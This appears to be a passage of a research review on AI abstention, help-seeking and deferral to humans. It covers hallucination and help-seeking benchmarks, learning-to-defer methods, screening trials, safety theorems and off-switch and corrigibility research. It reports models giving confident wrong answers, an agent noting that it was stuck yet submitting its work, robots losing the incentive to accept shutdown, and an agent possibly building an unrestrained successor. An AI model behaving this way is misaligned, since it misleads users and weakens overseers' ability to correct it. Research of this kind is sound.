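Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI systems, keeps a running comparison of newer models. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) put 6,000 hard factual questions to 36 models without search tools, and told them that abstaining was better than a wrong answer. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, which also include abstentions and partly correct answers. GPT-5 got 39% of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 81%, so it answered about half of all the questions wrongly. The net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones on a scale from −100 to 100. Claude 4.1 Opus scored highest, at 4.8, and only three models scored above zero.

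A year later, the best results are far better. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an edition from late 2026, leaves out the questions that had become too easy. Gemini 4 Carbon has a net score of 54 on it, and Gemini 4 Argon has a hallucination rate of 4%. In the harm formula, that hallucination rate would be a recognised share of roughly 96%.

The trend isn't uniform. Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate model that Artificial Analysis (2026) had measured by September, with 67.2% of answers correct. It attempted 93.4% of the questions, and its hallucination rate was 72.6%, up from 63.6% for Claude Fable 5. The extra right and wrong answers cancelled out in the net score. By the same rough conversion, the model recognised only about a quarter of the questions it couldn't answer. Anthropic described a similar change in Claude Mythos 5.1, which abstains less often than its predecessor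 and gives more right and more wrong answers. In July, Anthropic had also found that Claude Opus 5 stated answers confidently when it was unsure in a surprising number of cases.

So a model that knows more can be a worse judge of its limits. Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly, but it gave a wrong answer to a larger share of the rest instead of abstaining, so its wrong answers rose from about 22% of all questions to about 24%. Whether the extra right answers are worth the extra wrong ones depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Jackson and colleagues blame part of the problem on benchmarks that give credit for a lucky guess but none for an abstention. Developers can change that, and the range from 4% to 72.6% suggests that caution is partly a design choice.

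### Do agents know when to ask?

An agent partway through a long task has to notice that something is missing, decide that it cannot find it alone and ask someone a useful question. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, built 300 tasks to measure this, half in software engineering and half in querying databases. They took tasks that leading models could already do and added three to five gaps to each: missing facts, ambiguous requests or contradictory instructions. For example, a database task might ask for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent can discover most of the gaps only after it starts work. It can question a simulated colleague, who supplies the missing information if the question is about one of the gaps.

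With all the information supplied at the start, the models completed 75% to 89% of the tasks within three attempts. When they had to decide whether to ask for missing information, they completed 4% to 24%. GPT-5.4 asked about only 23% of the gaps in the database tasks and 27% in the software tasks, while Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% and 35%. In 45% of the cases where Claude's work departed from what the task required, Claude wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted the work anyway, much like the reasoning models that expressed doubt and still answered.

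Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller open model by rewarding relevant questions, penalising irrelevant or repeated ones, and adding a reward for the share of gaps it found. The model then asked better questions and completed more tasks. Training it only on databases also improved its questions in software engineering, and vice versa, so it seems to have learned something more general than a list of typical gaps.

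Newer models score much higher. In the December 2026 ranking on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page, Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38.3 and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 77.3, while GPT-5.4 scores 9.7 and GPT-6 Astra scores 65.3. Better programming skill alone could hardly produce such gains, because the designers chose gaps that an agent can't close by guessing or searching. However, they checked this with older models.

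These agents had instructions to ask when they were stuck, which commercial products don't always encourage. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, May 2026) ran tasks from the same benchmark in widely used coding tools and found that the agents seldom asked by default. Strongly worded instructions raised OpenAI's Codex from 7% of tasks completed to 53%, but Claude Code rose from 3% to 15% at best. Instructions that worked well in one product could do harm in another.

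*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three models on office tasks with incomplete instructions, in 100 sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of the sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Claude asked, their first question came, on average, at or a little before the halfway point of the work, which may be too late if an early step can't be undone.

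### Gaps that somebody has planted

These results support a fairly strong case for optimism. Scores on asking for help have risen several-fold between earlier and later models from the same companies, and a modest amount of training improves this skill on tasks the model wasn't trained on. The best hallucination rates have fallen to a few per cent. Models also often have a usable signal of doubt that they don't act on, which should be easier to fix than having no signal.

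But in each of these tests, somebody knew what was missing. HiL-Bench removed a fact, and human reviewers confirmed that the gap was realistic and had a single correct resolution. The questions in AA-Omniscience have known answers. The scores therefore measure how well a model detects the kinds of gaps people can foresee, and a hallucination rate of 4% does not measure the chance that it will miss a situation nobody has described.

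*Ambig-DS* (2026) suggests that how well agents notice one kind of gap in a task may reveal little about how well they notice another. It tests data-science agents on two suites of ambiguous tasks. In the first suite, Gemini 3.1 Pro was told to use questions sparingly, and it asked questions about 94% of the ambiguous tasks and none of the clear ones. In the second suite, where the ambiguity was about how to measure success, most agents rarely asked questions under the same instructions. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked about 5% of the ambiguous tasks, and GPT-5.4 asked about almost none. When agents did get answers, they used them well.

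A developer who learns of such a blind spot can train models to correct it, and next year's models may ask about success measures as readily as today's models ask about other things. That would reduce the number of missed cases, which supports the weak conclusion of the escalation argument. The strong conclusion also depends on kinds of cases that no test has included.

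## Does learning when to defer lead to fewer mistakes?

If a system abstains based only on its own confidence, it may hand a difficult scan to a doctor who is even more likely to misread it. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2018) proposed an alternative called "learning to defer", in which the system hands over a case when the person is more likely than the system to be right about it.

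Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, express the aim as one loss for the machine and the expert together:

*L* = E[(1 − *d*(*x*)) · 1{*f*(*x*) ≠ *y*} + *d*(*x*) · 1{*h* ≠ *y*}]

- *x* is the case and *y* the correct answer.
- *f*(*x*) is the model's answer and *h* the human expert's.
- *d*(*x*) is 1 if the system defers and 0 if it answers.
- 1{…} is 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise.
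- E is the average over all cases.

The loss is simply the team's error rate, since each case counts against whoever decided it. The error rate is lowest if the model always gives the most probable answer and the system defers whenever

Pr(*h* = *y* | *x*) ≥ max Pr(*y* = *k* | *x*)

The left side is the chance that the expert is right about this case, and the right side is the probability of the most likely answer *k*, which is the model's best possible chance of being right. The expert can beat even a perfect model if he knows something that isn't in the input, such as how the patient looked when she walked in.

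A network can't learn from this loss directly, because a count of mistakes changes in jumps and gives no direction in which to improve. Mozannar and Sontag add "defer" to the list of possible answers and train on a smooth substitute. Training raises the score of the correct answer on each example, and also raises the score of "defer" if the expert got that example right. In use, the system picks the option with the highest score. Mozannar and Sontag prove that the substitute is consistent, meaning a model that fully minimises it also minimises the real error rate.

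### Two patients

Suppose a hospital's model reads scans for two patients, and a system that goes by confidence abstains below 80%.

| Patient | Model's chance of being right | Doctor's chance | Confidence rule | Learning to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 60% | Doctor | Model |
| B | 90% | 97% | Model | Doctor |

Either way, the doctor reads one scan per pair. With 100 pairs of patients like these, the confidence rule leads to about 50 mistakes (40 by the doctor and 10 by the model), while learning to defer leads to about 33.

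The comparison also changes when asking is worthwhile. In the earlier invoice example, the agent asks a clerk whenever its chance of a mistake exceeds 2.5%, which assumes the clerk never errs. If the clerk can err, the agent should ask only when its own chance of a mistake exceeds the clerk's by more than 2.5 percentage points.

Learning when to defer requires good estimates of how likely the model and the person are to be right, and both estimates can be wrong in a strange case. If the model gives a 99% probability that a pedestrian in a yellow raincoat is a road sign, the system will hand the case over only if it estimates that the person has at least a 99% chance of being right. Most people would recognise the pedestrian, but the training data may contain no example that would teach the system this.

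### Knowing what the expert is good at

To learn when a doctor is right, a system needs the doctor's answers to many cases whose correct answers are known. Few hospitals have these for every doctor, and staff change. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen, 2025) describes a model that uses a handful of a person's past decisions to infer where that person tends to go wrong, then predicts the person's answers to thousands of other cases. A deferral system then trains on these predicted answers. In a test on sorting small pictures into ten classes, the researchers started with as few as 20 answers per expert. As they added more real answers, performance quickly approached that of a system trained on the full set of real answers.

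Their ten experts were computer programs, however. In the ten-class tasks, each was always right about eight of the classes and always wrong about the other two. The researchers chose that level of accuracy because the system would rarely defer to much weaker experts, and nearly perfect ones would make the model unnecessary. Two examples per class are enough to spot such a regular pattern, but they wouldn't show how a person handles a class that has never come up.

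Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) compared learned deferral with a confidence rule in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*. They took people's answers to ordinary small pictures, sorted the answers into three "experts" and added errors so that each expert was knowledgeable about only four of the ten classes. The model worked from noisy versions of the pictures, which made the experts worth consulting. The confidence rule kept a picture if the model was at least 50% confident and otherwise chose an expert at random. It got 61.5% of the pictures right, while learned deferral got 65.2%.

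Learned deferral achieved this gain while sending about 95% of the pictures to an expert, compared with 55% for the confidence rule. With a small penalty for each consultation, the average loss fell only from 0.413 to 0.395 on a scale from 0 to 1. Much of the improvement also came from choosing the right expert. The three experts were correct on about 58% to 80% of the pictures that learned deferral sent them, but on only 35% to 43% of those they received at random. A company with interchangeable reviewers would not benefit from choosing among them.

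### Experts who tire

The standard theory treats the expert's accuracy as fixed, although people become less accurate during a shift. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. They correctly cleared about 83% of healthy cases (their specificity) in the early morning and 72% in the late morning.

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) takes the expert's fatigue into account when deciding which cases to defer. The simulated expert improves during a short warm-up and then declines along an S-shaped curve. Only deferred cases add to the expert's workload. Deferring an easy case can therefore make the expert more likely to get a later, harder case wrong, so the system has to plan ahead. It learns by trial and error over sequences of 100 or 200 cases,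 with limits on how many it may defer.

They tested the method on everyday pictures, slides of colon tissue, microscope images of mouse bone and photographs sorted by emotion. On all four it beat deferral methods that ignore fatigue, by between 0.9 and 3 percentage points. These figures average accuracy over every level of coverage, from all cases going to the expert to none. The everyday pictures also served for a test of three kinds of expert, where each method could train on the expert's particular pattern of fatigue:

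| Simulated expert | Best method that ignores fatigue | Fatigue-aware method |
|---|---|---|
| Stays accurate | 78.8% | 79.6% |
| Tires normally | 73.1% | 76.9% |
| Tires fast | 67.4% | 72.4% |

The simulated expert who tired fast fell from more than 90% accuracy to less than 50% within 80 cases. Planning for fatigue helped most with this expert, but it recovered only part of the loss. With the expert who stayed accurate, sharing the work between expert and model was no better than leaving all of it to one of them. Zhang and colleagues also simulated an expert whose performance declined like that of real radiologists, who found 78% of cancers early in a run of 100 mammograms and 66% later. Their method still outperformed the alternatives.

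Mou and colleagues' system tracks whether the expert's recent answers were right and adjusts how much it defers, without assuming any particular curve. They tested it using the changes in accuracy of three real people who had labelled small pictures. For a person whose accuracy fell sharply late in the session, the combined accuracy of person and system rose from 90.4% with ordinary deferral to 93.7%. For the steadiest of the three, it rose from 93.9% to 94.8%. When the researchers replayed the people's actual answers, the gains were similar, at 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, but with only 200 answers per person, the smallest could be due to chance.

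Mou and colleagues then simulated a radiologist who reads chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital and tires over a working week. The chance that the team gives a patient with a condition a higher score than one without it rose from 0.792 to about 0.837 for a general group of patients, and from 0.774 to about 0.807 for emergency patients. They had exaggerated the radiologist's decline to make the methods easier to tell apart, so the size of these gains is weak evidence of what would happen in a real hospital.

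A system of this kind gets data on the expert's accuracy only from the cases it defers. If it stops deferring to a tired doctor, it can't detect that he has recovered after lunch. Mou and colleagues suggest sending him an occasional case to check. They also warn that if a system takes over more cases when it rates the expert as unreliable, human oversight shrinks, which is dangerous if the model is wrong. They want the expert to be able to override the system.

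### Experts who are busy or absent

A doctor may be sharp but have thirty scans waiting. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, work out what a system should do when reviewers have a queue. In their model the best policy is to defer when

*pL* > *M*(*q*)

Here *p* is the chance that the model's answer is wrong, *L* is the loss from a wrong answer, and *M*(*q*) is the penalty for adding a case to a queue that already holds *q* cases. The penalty includes the reviewer's time and the extra wait for later cases. This is Chow's rule with a penalty for deferring that rises as the queue grows. When the queue is full, the system can't defer.

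A simulation covered 50,000 rounds with reviewers of different speeds. The penalty was 2 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review and 0.1 per case for each round of waiting.

| Chance that a reviewer finishes a case in a round | System defers if the model's chance of being right is below | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 88% | 99.4% |
| 80% | 76% | 96.0% |
| 50% | 57% | 88.6% |
| 20% | 27% | 77.1% |

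The middle column is an average over the run. The reviewers in this simulation never make a mistake, so the whole drop in accuracy comes from cases they didn't see. The share of wrong answers rose from 0.6% to 23%. The average queue stayed below one case because the system answered more cases itself, so a manager who watched only the queue's length would not have noticed the problem.

Saketos and colleagues also show how such a system can get stuck with a wrong estimate of its model's accuracy. The system learns whether the model was right only in cases that a reviewer has handled. If the first few reviewed answers at some level of confidence happen to be right, the system may rate the model as reliable at that level, stop deferring and never get the evidence that would correct the estimate. Their remedy is to assume the lowest accuracy that the evidence so far allows, so that reviews continue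 until there is good evidence that the model is reliable.

The benefit of learning when to defer depends on how good the confidence signal is. Small language models answered each question 20 times, and the share of matching answers served as the signal. This share was informative in school mathematics but nearly useless on a set of about 187,000 medical exam questions, where a model with 4 billion parameters was right only 79% of the time even when all 20 answers agreed. On the medical questions, a system that used the share without adjusting it had 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as the best version that learned from reviewers.

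Experts can also be unavailable. Dang and colleagues simulated three experts who sorted 100,000 news stories into four categories. Each expert began with a 70% chance of being available, and that chance then drifted at random. Their areas of competence also shifted during the test. The system continued to send most of its questions to experts who answered them correctly, and its accuracy kept rising.

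They also prove a bound on how much the system's loss exceeds that of the best fixed strategy. Averaged over *T* cases, the excess shrinks at least as fast as *T*^(−1/3), so halving the bound takes eight times as many cases. The proof makes some technical assumptions about the loss and the class of models. It also requires the system to experiment in a share of cases, picking at random from all the possible answers and available experts to learn how good each option is. That share is 10% at the thousandth case and still 1% at the millionth. This is a reasonable way to learn to sort news stories, but nobody would want a car or a payment agent to try a random action in one case out of a hundred, because a single experiment could be disastrous even if the average loss over a long run is low.

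The adjustments for tired, busy and absent experts all make the model decide more cases alone when people are least able to help. This reduces mistakes on average, provided the model estimates its own accuracy correctly. But when a power cut stops hundreds of driverless cars at once, the queue for human help is long and the situation is unlike the training data. The policy then leaves more decisions to the model even though there is less reason to trust its confidence.

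### People who know that a case is hard

In these simulations, an expert is equally accurate on a case whether or not he knows that a machine deferred it. Bondi and colleagues tested this in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2022) by asking people to judge wildlife camera photographs that an AI system had deferred, with different information about the AI's output. People did significantly better when they were told that the AI had deferred the picture but not what it had guessed. So people's accuracy when they work alone may be the wrong number to put into the rule, and the wording of the request can change how accurate they are.

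In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them improved results when people alone beat the AI, but made results worse when the AI alone was better.

This evidence against deferral is weaker than it looks. In nearly all of the experiments, the AI gave advice and a person made every final decision, so people could overrule good advice on easy cases. A system that learns to defer decides those cases itself. But the finding does count against the common assumption that involving a person can only help. If the model is better than the reviewer even on the cases that are hard for it, sending them to the reviewer adds mistakes.

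### Breast screening

The best field evidence comes from mammography, where many European programmes have two radiologists read every examination. The system closest to the theory is CoDoC, which Dvijotham and colleagues described in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. It learns from past cases the range of AI confidence scores in which clinicians do better than the AI, and defers cases in that range to them. The AI alone decides the rest. On historical data from British screening, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false alarms than the standard double reading without missing more cancers, and it cut clinicians' workload by two-thirds. But these results were calculated from old records, so doctors did not receive the deferred cases and patients' care was not affected.

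The German PRAIM study, which Eisemann and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, covered about 463,000 women in real screening, of whom about 261,000 had their examinations read with AI support. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it, and they did not recall a larger share of women for further tests. The AI marked more than half of the examinations as normal, but radiologists read those too. If a radiologist cleared an examination that the AI had rated highly suspicious, an alert prompted a second look, and 204 women got a cancer diagnosis after such alerts. Radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the groups weren't randomised, and the results did not yet include cancers that both the radiologist and the AI missed.

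The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to an AI group or a control group. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, and one radiologist, who could also see the score, read each of the others. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination. Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that the AI group had 6.4 detected cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the control group, with 44% less reading work and almost the same rate of false alarms.

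Extra detections could include harmless tumours, so a better measure is the number of interval cancers, which are found between one screening and the next. Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026 that there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. The ratio of the two rates is 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. This rules out a large increase in missed cancers, which was the aim of the trial, but does not establish a decrease. Screening detected 80.5% of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group.

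MASAI strongly supports the idea that a machine can direct scarce human attention to where it does the most good. It is less direct evidence for letting a machine act alone, because a radiologist read every examination, including those with the lowest score, so coverage was zero. When a driverless car calls for help only in rare cases, no human checks its decisions in the others.

Screening also differs from other fields in how harm is distributed. A missed cancer can kill a woman, but one miss doesn't harm thousands of people, so the number of misses is a fair guide to the total harm. Even a trial of this size can't rule out rare failures. If a type of failure never occurred among the roughly 53,000 women in the AI group, its true rate could still be as high as one in 18,000. For a payment agent whose worst mistake costs 10,000 times as much as its usual one, a failure at that rate could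 account for a large part of the loss.

Mozannar and Sontag start from a loss that counts every mistake as 1. Training on this loss rewards a system equally for avoiding a $1,000 mistake and a $10 million one. Designers can weight mistakes by their cost so that the system defers dangerous cases more readily. But the system must first estimate how dangerous a case is, using data that may not include any cases of the most dangerous kind.

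## Can it be proved that asking for help prevents catastrophe?

The guarantees for selective prediction and learning to defer limit an average error rate, which is of little help if a single error can't be undone. A smaller body of theory addresses whether an agent can keep the total chance of such an error low by consulting a person.

The agent acts over *T* steps. At each step it sees an input describing its situation, and either picks an action or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. A catastrophe here is any irreparable error, including a fatal crash. The agent may ask often at first, but the share of steps in which it asks must shrink towards zero as *T* grows.

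### Why trial and error fails

Most learning algorithms with proven performance try every action now and then and keep what works. Theorists measure them by regret, the gap between the agent's result and that of a reference policy (a rule that assigns an action to each situation). The usual goal is sublinear regret, meaning that total regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, *T*, so the average regret per step goes to zero. That goal makes sense only if later successes can make up for an early mistake.

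Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that an action nobody has tried might turn out wonderfully or disastrously, and an agent that learns only by trying can't know which. They therefore let the agent ask, and they set a stricter goal. Their payoff for a step is the probability of getting through it without catastrophe, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of getting through all *T* steps. Regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's:

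*R* = ∏ μ(*x*, π(*x*)) − ∏ μ(*x*, *y*)

- *x* is the input at each step and *y* the agent's action.
- π(*x*) is the action the mentor would take.
- μ is the payoff, which may differ from step to step.
- ∏ multiplies over all *T* steps.

The expected value of *R* must go to zero, not just its average per step. An agent that runs a 0.1% risk of catastrophe at each step has only about one chance in 22,000 of avoiding catastrophe over 10,000 steps.

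### When asking is not enough

The agent can't ask about everything, so advice has to carry over to similar situations. Plaut and colleagues call this local generalization:

|μ(*x*, π(*x*)) − μ(*x*, π(*x*′))| ≤ *L*‖*x* − *x*′‖

If the agent in situation *x* does what the mentor would do in situation *x*′, the risk changes by at most a constant *L* times the distance between the two situations.

Even with this assumption, their first theorem is negative. In the worst case, an agent that asks in a shrinking share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, although the mentor never would:

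lim sup E[*R*] = 1 as *T* → ∞

Here sup stands for the worst case over all payoffs and mentors.

The proof divides the possible inputs into many sections and makes the safe action in each section independent of the safe actions in the others. Suppose there are a million steps, 10,000 sections, two actions and 1,000 questions, with *L* = 1. The agent never asks about at least 9,000 of the sections, and it guesses wrong in about half of those. A wrong action in this construction carries an average risk of catastrophe of one in 40,000, but the agent takes about 450,000 of them, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is less than one in 50,000.

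### When asking is enough

The positive theorem adds the assumption that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension *d*, the largest number of inputs to which policies in the class can assign two actions in every possible combination. Rules of the form "brake if the obstacle is nearer than some distance" have a VC dimension of 1. This version of the theorem also requires that inputs don't concentrate too heavily in any small region, and a number σ measures how spread out they are.

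The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy. It asks the mentor for help at random times and lowers the weight of policies that disagree with the answers. It usually follows a policy drawn according to these weights, but if the mentor has never answered with the proposed action on a nearby input, it asks first. Updating the weights limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and asking about unfamiliar inputs limits how dangerous each mistake can be.

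With this algorithm, the agent's extra risk of catastrophe and its rate of asking both go to zero:

E[*R*] = O((*dL*/σ) · *T*^(−1/(2*n*+1)) · log *T*)

E[*Q*] = O(*T*^((4*n*+1)/(4*n*+2)) · ((*d*/σ) log *T* + *D*^*n*))

*Q* is the number of questions, *n* is how many numbers it takes to describe an input, and *D* is the largest distance between two inputs. O(…) means "at most a constant times".

This result is close to the strong conclusion of the escalation argument, since it limits the total chance of catastrophe, but it weakens as the number of dimensions, *n*, grows. Counting only the powers of *T*, halving the risk bound takes 8 times as many steps if *n* is 1 and about 2 million times as many if *n* is 10. After a million steps, the corresponding factor in the share of steps on which the system asks for help is 10% for *n* = 1 and 72% for *n* = 10. A camera image has far more than ten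 dimensions, although a good summary of it might have fewer.

### Being useful as well as safe

A car that never leaves the garage avoids catastrophe. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, require the agent to earn reward too, in a world where its actions change what happens next and some changes are permanent. They compare the agent with a mentor who starts in the same place and goes their own way:

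Reg = E[Σ *r*(mentor's states and actions) − Σ *r*(agent's states and actions)]

Here *r* is the reward at each step. If the mentor's first action leads to lasting success and the agent's to lasting failure, the agent loses reward at every later step. Some older definitions of regret measure the agent's performance only in the situations it has got itself into, so under them it would count as having done well.

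They prove that an agent can do nearly as well as the mentor, on average per step, while asking less and less often:

Reg = O(*L* · *T*^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)) · (*d* log *T* + 1/σ))

The number of questions grows with the same power of *T*. With *n* = 10 the exponent is 21/22, so the average regret falls extremely slowly. Starting with recorded examples could help, since the agent would no longer have to cover the whole space with questions. The proof splits regret into the loss from ending up in worse situations than the mentor and the loss from acting worse in the situations the agent reaches. The earlier kind of theorem covers both, because "catastrophe" can stand for any event whose probability satisfies local generalization, including a move into a bad situation.

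### An agent that expects the worst

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, don't need a measure of distance. Their agent considers many world-models, each a hypothesis about how actions lead to observations and rewards, and updates their probabilities as evidence comes in. It takes the most probable models until they cover a share β of its belief, and picks the policy with the best worst case among them:

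π^β = argmax over π of min over ν of *V*(π, ν)

The agent defers to its mentor if, for every policy, the worst-case expected reward across world-models is zero. It also defers at random, more often when the mentor seems likely to do much better than the agent's own cautious plan. In the long run, the agent performs at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of deferring goes to zero.

The safety theorem concerns any event *E* that has never happened. With high probability, the agent will never be the one to cause it for the first time:

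Pr(agent never causes *E* first) ≥ 1 − (1 − β)/(*c* · *w*)

Here *w* is the probability the agent initially assigns to the true world-model. The proof uses a rival model that matches the true one until *E* happens and then predicts zero reward for ever. Its starting probability is *c* times *w*. Until *E* happens, no observation can favour the true model over this rival. A sufficiently pessimistic agent therefore keeps the rival among the models it considers, and any plan that causes *E* has a worst-case value of zero.

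If *w* is 1% and *c* is one in a thousand, a 99% guarantee requires the agent to consider all but one ten-millionth of its belief. Nobody has to describe the catastrophe in advance or even recognise it, so the guarantee is unusually relevant to unforeseen cases. But it doesn't cover a catastrophe that the mentor causes, or a repetition of one that has already happened. It also requires that the true world be among the agent's models and that a program of limited complexity be able to detect *E*. Above all, the calculation is feasible only for very simple sets of models.

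Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, get a similar result from a simpler agent. Its real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it considers a reward of −*L* possible (*L* is now the size of this imagined loss). Once it is used to good rewards, it has little to gain from anything new and much to lose. It hands control to a mentor whenever its expected value falls to −1 or below. It never causes *E* before a mentor does if

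*L* ≥ 2^(*K*(*E*) + *C*)

where *K*(*E*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises *E*, and *C* is a constant. Each extra bit doubles the *L* required, and the upper bound on the number of these handovers rises in proportion to *L*. The agent also avoids harmless novelties, and no computer can run it exactly. Ebtekar and Cohen warn that it might build a successor without the same restraint, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

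### The off-switch game

In these designs, a fixed rule makes the agent defer. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) ask when an agent would have its own reason to let a person stop it. In their model, a robot tries to do what is best for a person but isn't sure what she wants. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while she decides whether to switch it off.

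Suppose the robot thinks the action has an 80% chance of being worth 10 to her and a 20% chance of being worth −20.

| Robot's choice | She wants the action (80%) | She doesn't (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −20 | 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for her decision | 10 | 0 | 8 |

Waiting is worth 4 more than the next best option. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this difference Δ and prove that, with a person who always chooses correctly,

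Δ = min{E[*U* | *U* > 0] Pr(*U* > 0), E[−*U* | *U* < 0] Pr(*U* < 0)} ≥ 0

where *U* is the value of the action to her. So the robot never loses by waiting, and it gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad.

The incentive shrinks as the robot becomes surer that the action is good. If she sometimes makes mistakes, it can turn negative:

| Chance that the action is bad | Act at once | Wait, she never errs | Wait, she errs 5% of the time |
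|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.0 | 8.0 | 7.4 |
| 5% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 8.98 |
| 1% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 9.40 |
| 0% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.5 |

With a 5% error rate, the robot does better to act alone once the chance of harm is below about 2.6%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also derive a general formula for a robot whose belief about *U* follows a normal distribution with mean *m* and variance *v*:

Δ = *v* · E[*p*′(*U*)] − |*m*| · Pr(*C*)

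Here *p*(*U*) is the probability that the person allows an action of value *U*, *p*′ is its slope, and *C* is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. Uncertainty and good human judgement raise the first term. As *v* goes to zero, so does that term, leaving only the loss from mistaken overruling. The paper's example is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. Making the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants would strengthen the incentive but make the robot less useful.

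Researchers disagree about whether the fading incentive is a fault. Milli and colleagues, as summarised in *The Veto Variable* (2026), found that a robot with a good estimate of a person's preferences can serve an imperfect person better than one that always obeys. Carey replies in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) that the estimate may rest on a programmer's error, in which case the robot can lose its reason to obey a correct shutdown command. Carey's objection seems stronger for rare cases, because that is where a system is most likely to be confident and wrong. Carey would prefer obedience to depend on one small, verified module rather than on a correct model of everything the person values. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes ranking separate safety objectives strictly above the task, so that no amount of task reward can outweigh them.

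The person may also know too little. In an example from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), an assistant has code for deleting files. Only the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern, and only the user knows whether the operating system is the old version or the new one. Legacy code is worth 3 on the old version and −1 on the new one. Modern code is worth −5 on the old version and 5 on the new one. All four combinations are equally likely. If the assistant always asks permission without describing the code, the user's best policy is to agree only on the new version, for an average of 1. If the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to 1.75. If it could tell the user which code it had, always asking would be best, with an average of 2. But Garber and colleagues prove that adding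 a limited message channel can lead the assistant to defer less often under the best policy.

They also cite a proof by Freedman and Gleave that the original result holds only if asking the human carries no penalty. In the example above, a penalty of 0.3 per question would be enough to make the robot act alone when the chance of harm is 1%, even if the person never errs.

### Do real deployments meet the assumptions?

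The asking-for-help theorems guarantee only that the agent will do about as well as its mentor. A mentor with a one in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe at each step has less than one chance in 20,000 of getting through 100,000 steps without one, and an agent that matched this record would satisfy the theorem. Plaut and colleagues accept this, and suggest that it may be better to avoid a high-stakes application if no mentor is almost always safe. They also assume that the mentor follows a fixed policy, but real experts tire. Experienced people may come close to the ideal mentor on familiar problems, but a case that is new to the machine may also be new to them.

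In the theory, the mentor answers before the agent has to act, which suits a coding agent better than a car in traffic. The mentor must also answer every request, even during a surge. The total number of requests keeps growing, although the agent asks for help at a shrinking share of its steps.

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, think it may be impractical to give every AI system a human supervisor, and study an agent that can only act or abstain. They prove that it can learn safely if it starts with familiar inputs and moves carefully to less familiar ones. If every input is far from familiar, no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret. Their proofs also assume that abstaining is always safe, but stopping in a freeway lane is dangerous.

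The least realistic assumption is that the agent measures similarity correctly. Both asking-for-help algorithms need the exact distance from the current situation to earlier ones, which Plaut and colleagues compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, something nobody has built. They give the example of two spots on X-rays, 3 and 3.1 millimetres wide, which normally carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 millimetres, a suitable measure would have to place the two spots far apart before the agent had learned of the jump by asking. If the measure placed Koopman's pedestrian in a yellow raincoat close to road signs, the car would not ask for help. Cohen and Hutter's agent avoids this problem, but it relies on a calculation that nobody can carry out for a world as complicated as a city street.

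## What do self-driving disengagement records show?

For more than a decade, the main public evidence of how often self-driving cars needed a person on real streets came from California. Companies that tested the cars there had to send the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) a yearly count of disengagements, or switch-offs of the self-driving mode.

### What the companies reported

Each company with a testing permit reported its miles on public roads and every time the technology failed or the safety driver took over because of some concern, along with the location and circumstances. The rules exempted tests in other states, on private roads and in simulators, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026). They also exempted commercial services with a deployment permit and systems that a human must supervise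 constantly, such as Tesla's "Full Self-Driving".

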